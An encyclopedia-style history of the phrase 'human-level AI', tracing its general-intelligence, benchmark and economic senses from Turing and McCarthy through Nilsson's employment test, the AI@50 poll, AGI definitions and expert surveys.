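# "Human-level AI": the history of the term and its meanings

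## Three meanings of the phrase, and its beginnings from 1947 to 1974

Human-level AI, sometimes shortened to HLAI, is artificial intelligence that matches human intelligence. People have used the phrase since at least the early 1970s but have never agreed on a definition. Some use it to mean a machine with a mind as broad as a person's, some a machine that does as well as a person on a test, and others a machine that can take over a person's job. A system can meet one of these definitions without coming close to meeting the others, so a claim that human-level AI is near, distant or already here is hard to interpret unless the speaker says which meaning they intend.

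In the general-intelligence sense, the machine can learn and can handle unfamiliar problems as varied as those people handle. In the benchmark sense, it scores as well as people on a stated test or task. In the economic sense, it can do paid work as well as the people employed to do it, and sometimes also as cheaply. The surrounding words usually show which sense is meant. A named test and a percentage suggest the benchmark sense, and mention of occupations, wages or costs suggests the economic one. A speaker who emphasizes learning or dealing with the unexpected most likely means general intelligence.

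Suppose a firm builds a program to translate Portuguese contracts into English, and on five hundred contracts it makes no more mistakes than a panel of certified translators. The program is human-level in the benchmark sense. It is not human-level in the economic sense, because the agency that buys it still needs its staff. A translator also phones the client about an ambiguous clause and notices when a page is missing, and the program does neither. It falls much further short in the general-intelligence sense, since nobody could teach it bridge or ask it to plan a funeral. If the agency later rearranged the work so that the program could cover the whole job, the program would become human-level in the economic sense for that one occupation, but it would be no closer to general intelligence.

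The translator is an example of narrow AI, a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. The panel's score is a human baseline, the result of a particular group of people on a test, which testers compare with a machine's result. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a later name for AI of human breadth and now has several competing definitions. HLMI, an abbreviation used in surveys of experts, first stood for "human-level machine intelligence" and later for "high-level machine intelligence."

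### What "level" leaves open

Even after choosing a sense, the phrase remains imprecise because "level" implies a measurement but no scale is given. Müller and Bostrom (2016) deliberately avoided the term in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of expert opinion, finding human-level intelligence "a rather elusive notion that generates resistance". They asked instead about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. The complaint is fair, because the typical adult cannot translate a contract or fly an airliner. The comparison must therefore be with the typical translator or pilot, which is a much higher standard. Comparing the machine with the best person alive would set a higher standard still.

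The choice of tasks is also unsettled. Müller and Bostrom later thought they might have done better to specify whether "most professions" meant most entries on a list of occupations or the occupations in which most people work. Professions also include plumbing and nursing, which need a body, whereas a machine without a body could meet a definition confined to intellectual tasks. Definitions also differ in the number of machines they allow. Müller and Bostrom's wording describes a single system that can do all these jobs. The definition in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey of public opinion, uses the plural "machines" and requires them to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. A large enough collection of narrow programs could meet that definition even if none of them had a general mind.

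Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, tried to specify all of these choices. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) suggested the standard of a machine that could match the median-skilled paid worker in 95 percent of the occupations on the US government's list, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He then showed how these settings depend on the purpose. Someone interested in the job market might ask for 70 percent of occupations and a year of training, but at the same cost as a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ask for 90th-percentile skill at any price. The cost limit alone makes a large difference, because a machine translator that cost 10,000 times as much as a human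 one would meet Muehlhauser's first limit but would be too expensive to replace human translators.

He also pointed out that a machine is unlikely to match people at every occupation at once. By the time it matches them at the last occupation on the list, it will probably be far ahead of them at many others. On such a definition, a machine becomes "human-level" when its weakest required skill matches people's, however far its other skills exceed theirs.

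### The aim before the phrase

The ambition is older than the phrase. In February 1947 the British mathematician Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society that he wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He went further in a report, *Intelligent Machinery*. The Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), dated the report to 1947, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in a 2018 essay, dated it to 1948. Michie noted that some date the birth of the field from the report. According to Brooks, Turing considered a machine that would fully imitate a person, whose brain, perhaps too large to carry, would control its body from a distance. The sensors and motors of the time were not good enough, so Turing proposed to begin with games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent with translation and mathematics.

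Turing's better-known paper of 1950, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, introduced what people now call the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and must decide whether it is a person or a machine. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of deciding correctly after five minutes. (Brooks reverses the figure, giving the machine a 70 percent chance of success.) The questioner may raise any subject, and Turing clearly meant the test as evidence of something broader than skill at the test, although a pass mark of this kind seems to fit the benchmark sense of "human-level AI".

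The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal, dated August 31, 1955, for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon based the proposal on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This is the general-intelligence sense, since the conjecture covers every part of the mind. Brooks remarks that the proposal does not describe what human intelligence is. The conjecture also does not specify a level of performance, so a machine might simulate every feature of intelligence but do all of it badly.

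Müller and Bostrom write that the field moved quickly from this conjecture to promises of "general human-level AI within a few decades". That wording is their own, from some sixty years later, and the early forecasters used other words. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that the problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Both predictions are about how broad machines' abilities would become. Muehlhauser quotes them in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a 2016 study for which he went back to the original texts.

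Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would, within twenty years, be technically capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Later accounts often date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and quotes the surrounding passage, which is much less dramatic. Simon went on to apply the doctrine of comparative advantage, under which machines take over the tasks where their lead over people is greatest, and people keep those where it is smallest, even if machines could do these too. He expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face.

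Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have had anything like human-level machine intelligence in mind, but the passage does not quite support that. Comparative advantage determines who gets the work, not who is able to do it, and Simon's statement about ability has no exceptions. In the same paragraph, he forecast both machines that were human-level in the economic sense and a workforce that kept many of its jobs. The same distinction between ability and employment applies to modern claims that machines "can do" all human work.

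### The words appear, 1972 and 1973

By April 1972 McCarthy, now at Stanford, was writing about "human level AI" in a letter to Michie, who was organizing a meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence for that June at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. The historian Rosamund Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, identifies the letter, dated April 21, as the text of McCarthy's planned speech. McCarthy thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but he would not say when, because some fundamental discoveries were missing. It might take five years or five hundred. This remark about timing became a favorite of his, and when Muehlhauser looked for its origin, he found nothing earlier than a 1977 article, five years after the letter.

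McCarthy used the phrase to contrast the consequences of human-level AI with those of "low level developments" that needed only existing knowledge. He expected the effects of those developments to resemble other gains in productivity. Powell notes that the people at the Serbelloni meeting used "AI" and "machine intelligence" interchangeably for machines with intelligence comparable to that of humans. The longer name may have become useful once there were working programs that counted as AI but fell far short of human intelligence, because "AI" alone no longer identified the field's goal.

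Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first and last days of the meeting. For one item, they estimated when machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans" would arrive, on a scale from five to fifty years. He then gave the survey to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists in or near the field and published the results in *Nature* on February 23, 1973. The caption to his graph gives the item as a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level".

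Michie defined neither "adult" nor "level" there, so each respondent had to supply a meaning. The same graph has a separate curve for the years until "significant industrial spin-off", so Michie probably did not treat usefulness to industry as the mark of an adult human level. Another question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

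For the main question, Müller and Bostrom take five points from the graph and print them as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people, since Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the number of respondents at sixty-three. If they are counts, 29 percent chose twenty years or less, 31 percent chose fifty and 40 percent chose more than fifty. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, include a table of what appear to be the same data, from which Muehlhauser gives 27, 32 and 42 percent. These figures are close enough to the shares calculated from the counts to rule out Müller and Bostrom's percentages. The counts also fit the summary in *Michie Survey*, by the AI forecasting research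 project AI Impacts, which describes the respondents as roughly divided among the three answers.

The median answer was therefore fifty years, which pointed to 2022. Grace observes that this was longer than the median in almost all later surveys, which ranged from thirty to forty years, and she doubts the common story that early researchers always expected success within twenty. The poll supports her only roughly because, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out, it seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so anyone who expected to wait thirty-five had to round. By 1972 the respondents had also seen more than fifteen years of slow progress since Dartmouth, unlike Simon in 1957.

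In Michie's article, the benchmark and general-intelligence senses were already far apart. He reported that DENDRAL, a program for working out chemical structures, outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of organic compound, and that Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to play like a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. Neither result persuaded him that a machine of human intelligence existed, which he judged by seven abilities, including making plans, recovering when a plan fails, accepting new goals and learning general lessons from experience. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon and back scored properly on only one of the seven, because its programmers had prepared a routine for every probable situation. Michie thought a walk to the tobacconist was much harder, because the stairs may be blocked or the front door locked, and no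 programmer can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

Other writers used similar language that year. Firschein and colleagues judged machines to be "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. In a memorandum of May 1973, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that machines would ultimately be capable of "any intellectual task humans can do", but that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a program that would achieve this by a given time. He also used human ability as a standard for single faculties. He thought computer vision of "human or primate capability" was then out of reach, but that something well short of it might soon be good enough for industry or for a self-driving car.

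There is no good reason to call the 1972 letter or the 1973 caption the first use of the phrase, because "human level" is ordinary English and an older example may well turn up.

### McCarthy's draft of 1974

McCarthy's fullest account from these years is a draft article for general readers, which he saved on his laboratory's computer in May 1974. He wrote that the ultimate practical goal of AI was a program with all the intellectual capabilities of a human, and more if possible. A few lines later he called this "a program with human level intelligence". He thought the goal was not near and declined to estimate a date, because conceptual breakthroughs were needed before anyone could know what programs to write.

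According to the draft, the better chess programs had tournament ratings of about 1750, while master level began at 2200. The best checkers program played at master level, and a program had beaten the best human players at kalah, a simpler board game. The best go program lost to absolute beginners. McCarthy valued such games because they made it easy to compare a program's performance with a person's. He defended chess against critics who wanted AI to work on government policy by saying that geneticists study fruit flies and not elephants.

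But McCarthy did not equate a high score with intelligence. A good chess program could only play chess. An intelligent program would learn chess as a person does, rather than have the game built in, and would apply the same general ability to other problems. No such program existed in 1974. It would have to be general both in what it knew and in how it could use that knowledge, and McCarthy began to list the requirements. The program would have to know about events in time and how its own actions and other people's affect them. It would have to compare situations and prefer one to another. It would have to know that material objects move, break and consist of smaller objects, and that it is itself a material object. It would also have to know about knowledge, including where to get it, such as that telephone operators know telephone numbers or that Bill might know Christine's. He admitted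 that the list was only a sample and that nobody had written a complete one, "more from confusion than from lack of diligence".

So McCarthy meant the term in the general-intelligence sense, and his test was the range of things a program could learn and do. He did not expect machines to remain at the human level for long. In the 1972 letter he had dismissed the science-fiction picture of robots and people as equal partners, because a machine as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. He argued similarly in the draft that anyone who could build a machine as intelligent as people could make it much smarter simply by adding speed and memory. He left mostly open what people should then do with it, writing that to decide at that stage was like making up a recipe for rabbit stew before learning how to catch a rabbit.

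## A name for the original goal: McCarthy, Nilsson and the Dartmouth anniversary, 1995 to 2006

McCarthy had used "human level AI" in 1972 to distinguish the field's goal from more modest programs. By the 1990s, most of the field was working on such programs. Researchers had learned that they could build useful systems by keeping the task small. An expert system, for instance, applied a few hundred rules gathered from specialists to a single problem, such as choosing an antibiotic. People who still wanted a machine with a person's range of abilities called their goal "human-level AI". Its best-known advocates, McCarthy and his Stanford colleague Nils Nilsson, often used the phrase to criticize the rest of the field.

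*Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) described a shift from programs meant to have people's general problem-solving abilities to "performance programs", highly competent in one specialized area. Nilsson believed that AI was about to turn back toward general programs, which would use the performance programs as tools. A general program would then not need to be good at everything itself. In his history of the field, Nilsson (2010) recalls that he called such systems "habile", meaning that they could learn to use tools as people do.

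Nilsson returned to the subject in 2006 with a mountaineering comparison in *Routes to the Summit*. In the early years, he wrote, the climbing was easy and the climbers expected to reach the top soon. When it became harder, some decided it was nobler to help people along the route. Others found their equipment so useful that they left for the "green valleys" of biology, business and defense. In this account, researchers abandoned the original goal partly because the methods developed for it were so successful elsewhere.

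### McCarthy and the barometer

McCarthy was harsher about the change. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he wrote that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that made human-level AI impossible. Those definitions left to humans part of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself.

*From here to human-level AI* (McCarthy, 2007) was written about a decade before it appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. It cites a 1998 textbook and describes McCarthy's 1959 paper on common sense as almost forty years old. A lecture abstract from spring 1998, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* (McCarthy, 1998), has nearly the same wording but adds a warning that the redefinitions impede progress, "especially by students". The "present" AI systems that McCarthy criticizes are therefore those of the 1990s.

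People were still deciding which facts mattered to the task. In what McCarthy called a bounded informatic situation, someone has made that decision in advance. An astronomer who calculates a comet's orbit from Newton's law of gravity has chosen to ignore the gas escaping from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to write a new theory. Adding probabilities does not remove this limit, because a person must still list the possibilities. McCarthy thought that almost all, and perhaps all, experimental work in AI had taken place in bounded situations. People usually have to act in the common sense informatic situation, where they know only some of the facts and nobody has fixed which facts could be relevant.

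His example came from a physics journal's discussion of how to grade an exam. The student must find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner expects the student to take readings at the bottom and the top, and to multiply the difference in the height of the mercury by the ratio of mercury's density to that of air. For a fifty-meter building, the difference is between four and five millimeters. But the student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. A student might even ignore the barometer, count the stories and allow ten feet for each.

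A program that contains only the pressure formula can produce the expected answer but cannot grade the others. To grade the second answer, it would need ordinary facts about buildings and roofs, as well as Galileo's law of falling bodies, *s* = ½*gt*², which gives a height of about fifty meters for a fall of 3.2 seconds. To grade the janitor's answer, it would need to know what janitors know and why someone might want a barometer. McCarthy argued that nobody could write down beforehand everything an answer might draw on.

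He then described several abilities that people use in such situations. One is nonmonotonic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that further information may overturn. In ordinary mathematical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. A travel agent reasons nonmonotonically in assuming that a customer will meet the unstated conditions for boarding an aircraft, such as wearing clothes, unless there is some sign of trouble. The physics student similarly infers that a barometer in a physics exam is there to measure pressure. This kind of inference lets a person turn an open situation into a bounded one and reopen it later.

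McCarthy's own method for formalizing such reasoning, circumscription, assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) gave the example of a system with three premises: things normally do not fly, birds are an exception, and penguins are an exception among birds. The system concludes that all birds except penguins fly and that nothing else does. This conclusion goes beyond the premises, which do not rule out other exceptions, such as an injured bird.

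A theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 shows why this required a new kind of logic. McCarthy explained in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that standard first-order logic can already derive every sentence that is true in all the cases its premises allow. A system that derives anything more must sometimes derive a sentence that is false in one of those cases. Nonmonotonic systems derive sentences that are true in the cases they treat as preferred, even if those sentences are false in other cases. In 2006 McCarthy wrote that nobody had yet discovered a sufficiently general way to do this.

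People also reason with approximate concepts, which have no exact boundaries. McCarthy observed that for many rocks there is no fact about whether they belong to Mount Everest, yet it is true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed the mountain in 1953. Feeding a chicken is good for it and wringing its neck is bad for it, although nobody can say exactly what a chicken's welfare consists of. He thought looking for precise definitions of such concepts was a waste of time.

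Elaboration tolerance is the ability to add a fact without starting again. McCarthy illustrated it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A program that only counts the people on each bank can solve it. The 2004 slides add that one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. A person can use this extra fact without starting again, but a programmer would have to redesign the counting program. McCarthy required a human-level system to revise its own concepts rather than depend on a person to revise them.

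McCarthy used the term in its general-intelligence sense, as in his 1974 draft, but explained more precisely what generality requires. He insisted that these requirements applied to any machine, whether it used logic or a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting connections between many simple units). He also doubted that faster computers or bigger neural networks would be enough without fundamental new ideas. His doubt about size looks weaker now, because larger networks have brought much of the progress since then, though new designs and training methods also contributed.

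McCarthy offered no way to measure human-level AI. In 2004 he repeated, much as he had said in 1972, that it might take five years or five hundred. In a colloquium abstract, *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy (2005) wrote that basic research should be judged by whether it advanced the goal, and noted that no program could learn a branch of science from textbooks on the Web. In a short manifesto on the future of AI, also from 2005, he made human-level AI the long-term goal but conceded that it was "not directly definable". This is consistent with his view of approximate concepts, under which one can be certain that a chess program of 2005 was not human-level without knowing exactly where the boundary lies. But a research agency or an investor could learn little from this about how far the field had come.

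### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson used the phrase in its economic sense in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* In a passage quoted by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), he argued that real human-level AI "would necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks that people perform for pay. He therefore suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. The fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress toward human-level AI.

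Nilsson took the jobs for his test from America's Job Bank, which he described in his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, as a list of more than 1,500 jobs. His sample, included in long extracts from the 2005 article in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, has computer programmers, paralegals and geographers, but also dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides and marriage counselors, so a machine without a body could not pass. Nilsson expected even colleagues who wanted human-level AI to protest that the test was far too difficult. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant. "After all," he wrote, "humans do all of those things."

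*What is AGI?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls Nilsson's test a bit unfair because no single human does all the jobs that humans do, although it prefers the test to the alternatives it considers. The post also notes that Nilsson changed the test within his article. He first wrote of performing jobs, then decided that being able to automate them was enough, whether or not anyone did so. He reasoned that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. The change also keeps wages and laws from affecting the result, but someone must then judge a capability that no employer has tried. MIRI suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job, which would turn the economic sense of the term into a large collection of benchmarks.

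Nilsson's fraction counts jobs, not the people in them, so it can differ greatly from the share of workers whose jobs machines can do. Suppose a million people work in twenty jobs, and machines can do five of those jobs acceptably. Nilsson's fraction is 25 percent, whichever five they are. If the five are small occupations, such as geographer and proofreader, with 40,000 workers between them, machines can do the jobs of only 4 percent of the workforce. If they include retail sales and cleaning and employ 600,000, the figure is 60 percent.

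Suppose instead that a system can do 80 percent of the tasks in each of the twenty jobs. It would score zero on the employment test because it can't do any of the jobs completely. Yet it can do most of the tasks that people perform for pay, which is what Nilsson said human-level AI would imply. It could also eliminate most jobs. If all tasks take equally long and an employer can combine the remaining ones, one worker could do what is left of five people's jobs, and the other four workers would no longer be needed.

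The test also does not fully follow from the inference. If human-level AI implies that machines can do most paid work, then a machine that fails the test is not human-level, but passing does not prove human-level intelligence. As with GovAI's definition, a large enough collection of narrow systems could in principle pass, with one system for each entry on the list.

Nilsson saw this possibility, and in the 2005 article he preferred general-purpose, educable systems, which could learn or be taught any of the jobs, to a collection of special-purpose ones. His best argument is in a 1996 challenge that he quotes in his history. He asked for a robot that could run errands and do odd jobs in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. The people in the building would know what the robot could sense and move, but not what its programmers had planned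 for. He did not think its builders could supply a program for every request in advance, so the robot would have to plan and learn.

This argument is strong for the office robot, because new requests arrive all year, but weaker for the employment test, whose list of jobs is fixed and available to the builders. A version of the test that added unfamiliar jobs and limited training time would come much closer to what Nilsson wanted. He seems to have accepted that the test was incomplete, since he later wrote that human-level AI implies "at least" knowing how to build machines that can do what people are paid for. In the 2008 slides he asked whether some combination of separate skills would add up to human-level AI, but did not answer.

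Other critics objected to the goal itself. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, whose case Nilsson summarizes, pointed out that programs already outperformed people in many areas, so the human level might be too modest an aim. They added that airplanes fly without mimicking birds and that there is no shortage of humans. Nilsson replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, however many workers there were, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it. The airplane comparison does little to weaken the employment test, because a machine may pass it by any method. Brynjolfsson objects to the economic result. He fears that machines built to replace workers would concentrate power and leave everyone else unable to improve their position, which he calls the "Turing Trap". Nilsson expected total output to rise as machines took over jobs, and thought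 society would have to find ways to share the wealth.

### The Dartmouth anniversary

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a three-day conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years since the 1956 summer workshop. Five of the original participants came: McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Oliver Selfridge, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. McCarthy wrote that year that in 1956 he had hoped for a breakthrough toward human-level AI. It had not happened, and there was still no widely accepted, plausible plan for reaching it. The greatest successes had been programs for particular tasks, such as playing chess or driving off-road, and he remarked that the chess programs "do not know that they are chess programs".

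The speakers disagreed about whether human-level AI required a return to the study of the mind. Pat Langley argued that it did. Peter Norvig of Google pointed to the success of other methods, such as statistical translation between Arabic and English by a team with no Arabic speakers. That was a good result for a performance program, but Langley could have accepted it without changing his view of what human-level AI needed.

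Asked about the next fifty years, McCarthy thought human-level AI likely but not assured by 2056, a more definite forecast than his usual five or five hundred years. Selfridge expected computers to plan better and to incorporate feelings by then, but not to reach the human level. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination, while Solomonoff believed that really smart machines were not far off. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was confident that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test within twenty-five years, but many of those present disagreed. Nilsson reports that in 2002 Kurzweil had accepted a $20,000 bet from the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that no computer would pass by 2029. Kurzweil's forecast uses the benchmark sense of the term, since it has a stated test and a deadline. It does not directly contradict Selfridge's, because a machine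 might pass for a person in typed conversation and still fall short of what Selfridge meant by the human level.

The organizers also polled the audience with wireless voting devices. They did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom later obtained them and printed a selection. One question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 6 chose within 10 years, 3 chose 11 to 25 years, 14 chose 26 to 50 years, 50 chose more than 50 years, and 50 chose never. Only 19 percent expected it by 2056, the year by which McCarthy thought human-level AI likely.

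The poll's wording closely follows the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 and sets a much stricter condition than the employment test. A machine could do all the jobs on Nilsson's list, including paralegal and dishwasher, without simulating human humor or forgetting. The poll is therefore poor evidence about when the voters expected machines to do people's jobs.

AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) repeats Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably college students, not experts, and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. The audience included prominent researchers, a few theoreticians, and several dozen students whose attendance the US defense research agency DARPA had funded. These students, however, were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, so they knew more about the field than the word "college" suggests. Nobody has published a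 breakdown that separates their votes from those of the senior researchers.

The second caution could explain many of the "never" answers. Someone who counts conscious experience as an aspect of intelligence, and thinks no program can have it, must answer "never" even if they expect machines to do all human work. Two other items that Müller and Bostrom print fit this explanation. They asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations, and its architecture, well enough to create a "machine simulation of human thought". On basic operations, 19 of 89 answered "never", and on architecture, 15 of 110 did. If the same 123 people were voting throughout, at most 28 of them answered "never" to the architecture item or skipped it. So at least 22 of the 50 who thought machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence thought people would one day understand the brain's architecture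 well enough to simulate thought. Their doubts were probably about the word "every", though it is unclear from the figures whether they had in mind consciousness or something else, such as More's imagination.

The wording also makes it risky to compare this poll with Michie's of 1972, in which about 60 percent expected machines at "adult human level" within fifty years. Some of the drop to 19 percent may reflect a real loss of confidence, since the voters of 2006 knew how hard the intervening decades had been. But Michie's respondents did not have to believe that a machine could simulate every aspect of a person's intelligence, and his graph has no category for "never".

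## AGI, HLMI and the Prague conference: the newer terms since 2002

By the time of the Dartmouth anniversary, some researchers who shared McCarthy's goal were calling it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The phrase goes back at least to 1997, when the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that could reason with general knowledge and replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the term then. Around 2002 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book on machines with broad abilities. An annual AGI conference followed, organized by the Artificial General Intelligence Society. The society dates the first meeting to 2006, but the 2018 meeting was the eleventh, so the numbered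 series must have begun in 2008.

The society tells much the same history of the field as Nilsson did, and adds that a growing number of researchers wanted to return to the original goal. These researchers now had their own meeting under the new name, but the name also marked them as a group. Müller and Bostrom avoided "artificial general intelligence" in the questionnaire they wrote in 2012, because terms already in use would have associated the survey with particular groups or opinions.

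### Where AGI and human-level AI parted

At first the two terms usually meant the same thing. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) joined them in the title of *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* and abbreviated the whole phrase as "AGI". The article had twelve authors, including Goertzel, and grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. The group thought human intelligence was too varied to measure a machine's progress toward it in detail, so they adopted Nilsson's goal of automating most paid work and his preference for one system that can learn any job.

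Adams and colleagues added conditions that the employment test lacks. The system must take on new tasks without reprogramming, and it must work in an open environment, where it cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events. The second condition is close to McCarthy's common sense informatic situation. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in early 2011, did not meet the first. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of it before it could work in insurance or a call center. Adams and colleagues compared this to operating on a person's brain before each new sort of task.

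They arranged their milestones by the stages of a child's mental development, from infancy to adulthood, rather than taking them from Nilsson's list of jobs. For this they used the theories of the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky. This was sensible when no machine was close to learning jobs in general, since it let researchers recognize partial progress. But the article's goal was economic and its milestones were about general intelligence. To connect the two, they only assumed that a system which develops as a child does will end up employable.

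MIRI also treated the terms as equivalent in 2013, and used an imaginary "Kludge AI" to explain what both exclude. Kludge AI would combine the best narrow programs in a single system, and would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. MIRI conceded that individual people are also poor or mediocre at most things and good at only a few. But a person, unlike Kludge AI, can apply what they learn in one field to another.

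Unlike "human-level AI", "AGI" does not have to imply a particular level of ability. Goertzel describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited computing resources, without mentioning people. On that view, a general machine could be no more capable than a small child, or far more capable than any adult. The society's wording allows for this, since the society refers to "human-level intelligence" and, "more broadly", to AGI.

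OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Legg and Goertzel had wanted a name for breadth of mind sixteen years earlier, but this definition, perhaps the best known, is about paid work. It shares Nilsson's economic sense, but he counted jobs that machines could do acceptably, whereas OpenAI requires machines to do better than people and weighs work by its value, so surgery counts for more than dishwashing. The charter's definition has no condition about learning or unfamiliar problems, and the plural "systems" allows a collection of specialized machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) has a similar definition but requires only work "at or above human level", across a wide range of domains.

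### New York, 2016, and Prague, 2018

Four months after OpenAI published its charter, more than 500 people met in Prague for an event that used the older term, "human-level AI." *Call for Papers for AGI'18, BICA'18, and NeSy'18* (Besold, 2018) announced it for August 22–25 as the second multi-conference on human-level AI, after one in New York in 2016. It combined the AGI conference with BICA, a conference on computer architectures inspired by biological minds, and NeSy, a workshop on joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning, the kind of explicit logic that McCarthy favored.

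GoodAI, an AI company in Prague, has described its role in two ways. Its *HLAI Conference* page credits Tarek Besold with creating the event and calls the company the "local host", but the last line names GoodAI as the organizer. In a blog post, *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, the company's chief executive also credits his team with organizing it (Rosa 2018). These accounts are compatible, since Besold was the general chair and each of the three meetings had its own chair, while GoodAI's staff handled the local arrangements and put on a program for a wider audience. Besold's call also presents the three-part format as a repeat of the New York meeting, which supports the account that he created the event and GoodAI hosted it.

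The three communities had no common method, and only one called its subject AGI. The AGI conference's organizers wanted contributions toward thinking machines "at the human level and possibly beyond". BICA's organizers wrote of "human-like AI" and asked whether a paper would help "make machines our friends" or explain how the mind works. NeSy's organizers wanted to connect perception with reasoning and planning, and they listed fraud prevention and software engineering among suitable applications, neither of which requires a human-like mind.

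"Human-level AI" therefore worked as an umbrella term, because it was old and loose enough for a logician, a brain researcher and an AGI researcher to accept. They might not all have accepted "AGI". But "human-like" and "human-level" are different properties. A robot could have humanlike moods and lapses of memory and still be useless at most jobs, while a machine that does those jobs well may work in ways no person does.

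Some of the organizers conflated the two properties. GoodAI's chief operating officer, Olga Afanasjeva, told Velinger (2018), in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*, that general AI would have to be much closer, at least initially, to how humans operate. Her example was a robot sent to fetch something from the next room, which should not break through the wall to get it. She also said that more than 40 percent of the attendees who had so far answered an online poll expected AGI within five to ten years. People who attend a conference on human-level AI are likely to be optimistic about it, so the figure is a poor guide to opinion in the field.

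### From "human-level" to "high-level"

More careful surveys had begun nine years earlier at another AGI conference, AGI-09, where Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 attendees for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). Despite the title, they asked when AI would reach four specific milestones: passing a third-grade school test, passing the Turing test, doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize and becoming superhuman. The median dates for an even chance were 2030 for the third-grade test, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-worthy research.

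Specific milestones remove only some of the vagueness. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, some participants asked which Turing test was meant, and the interviewers told them to think of a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one, which a chatbot might pass by tricks. The participants also disagreed about the order of the milestones, though none expected the superhuman one first. Baum and colleagues concluded that most experts expected human-level AI "within upcoming decades". That holds whichever milestone counts as human level, but a more exact date would depend on the choice, since the estimates for the third-grade and Nobel Prize milestones are fifteen years apart.

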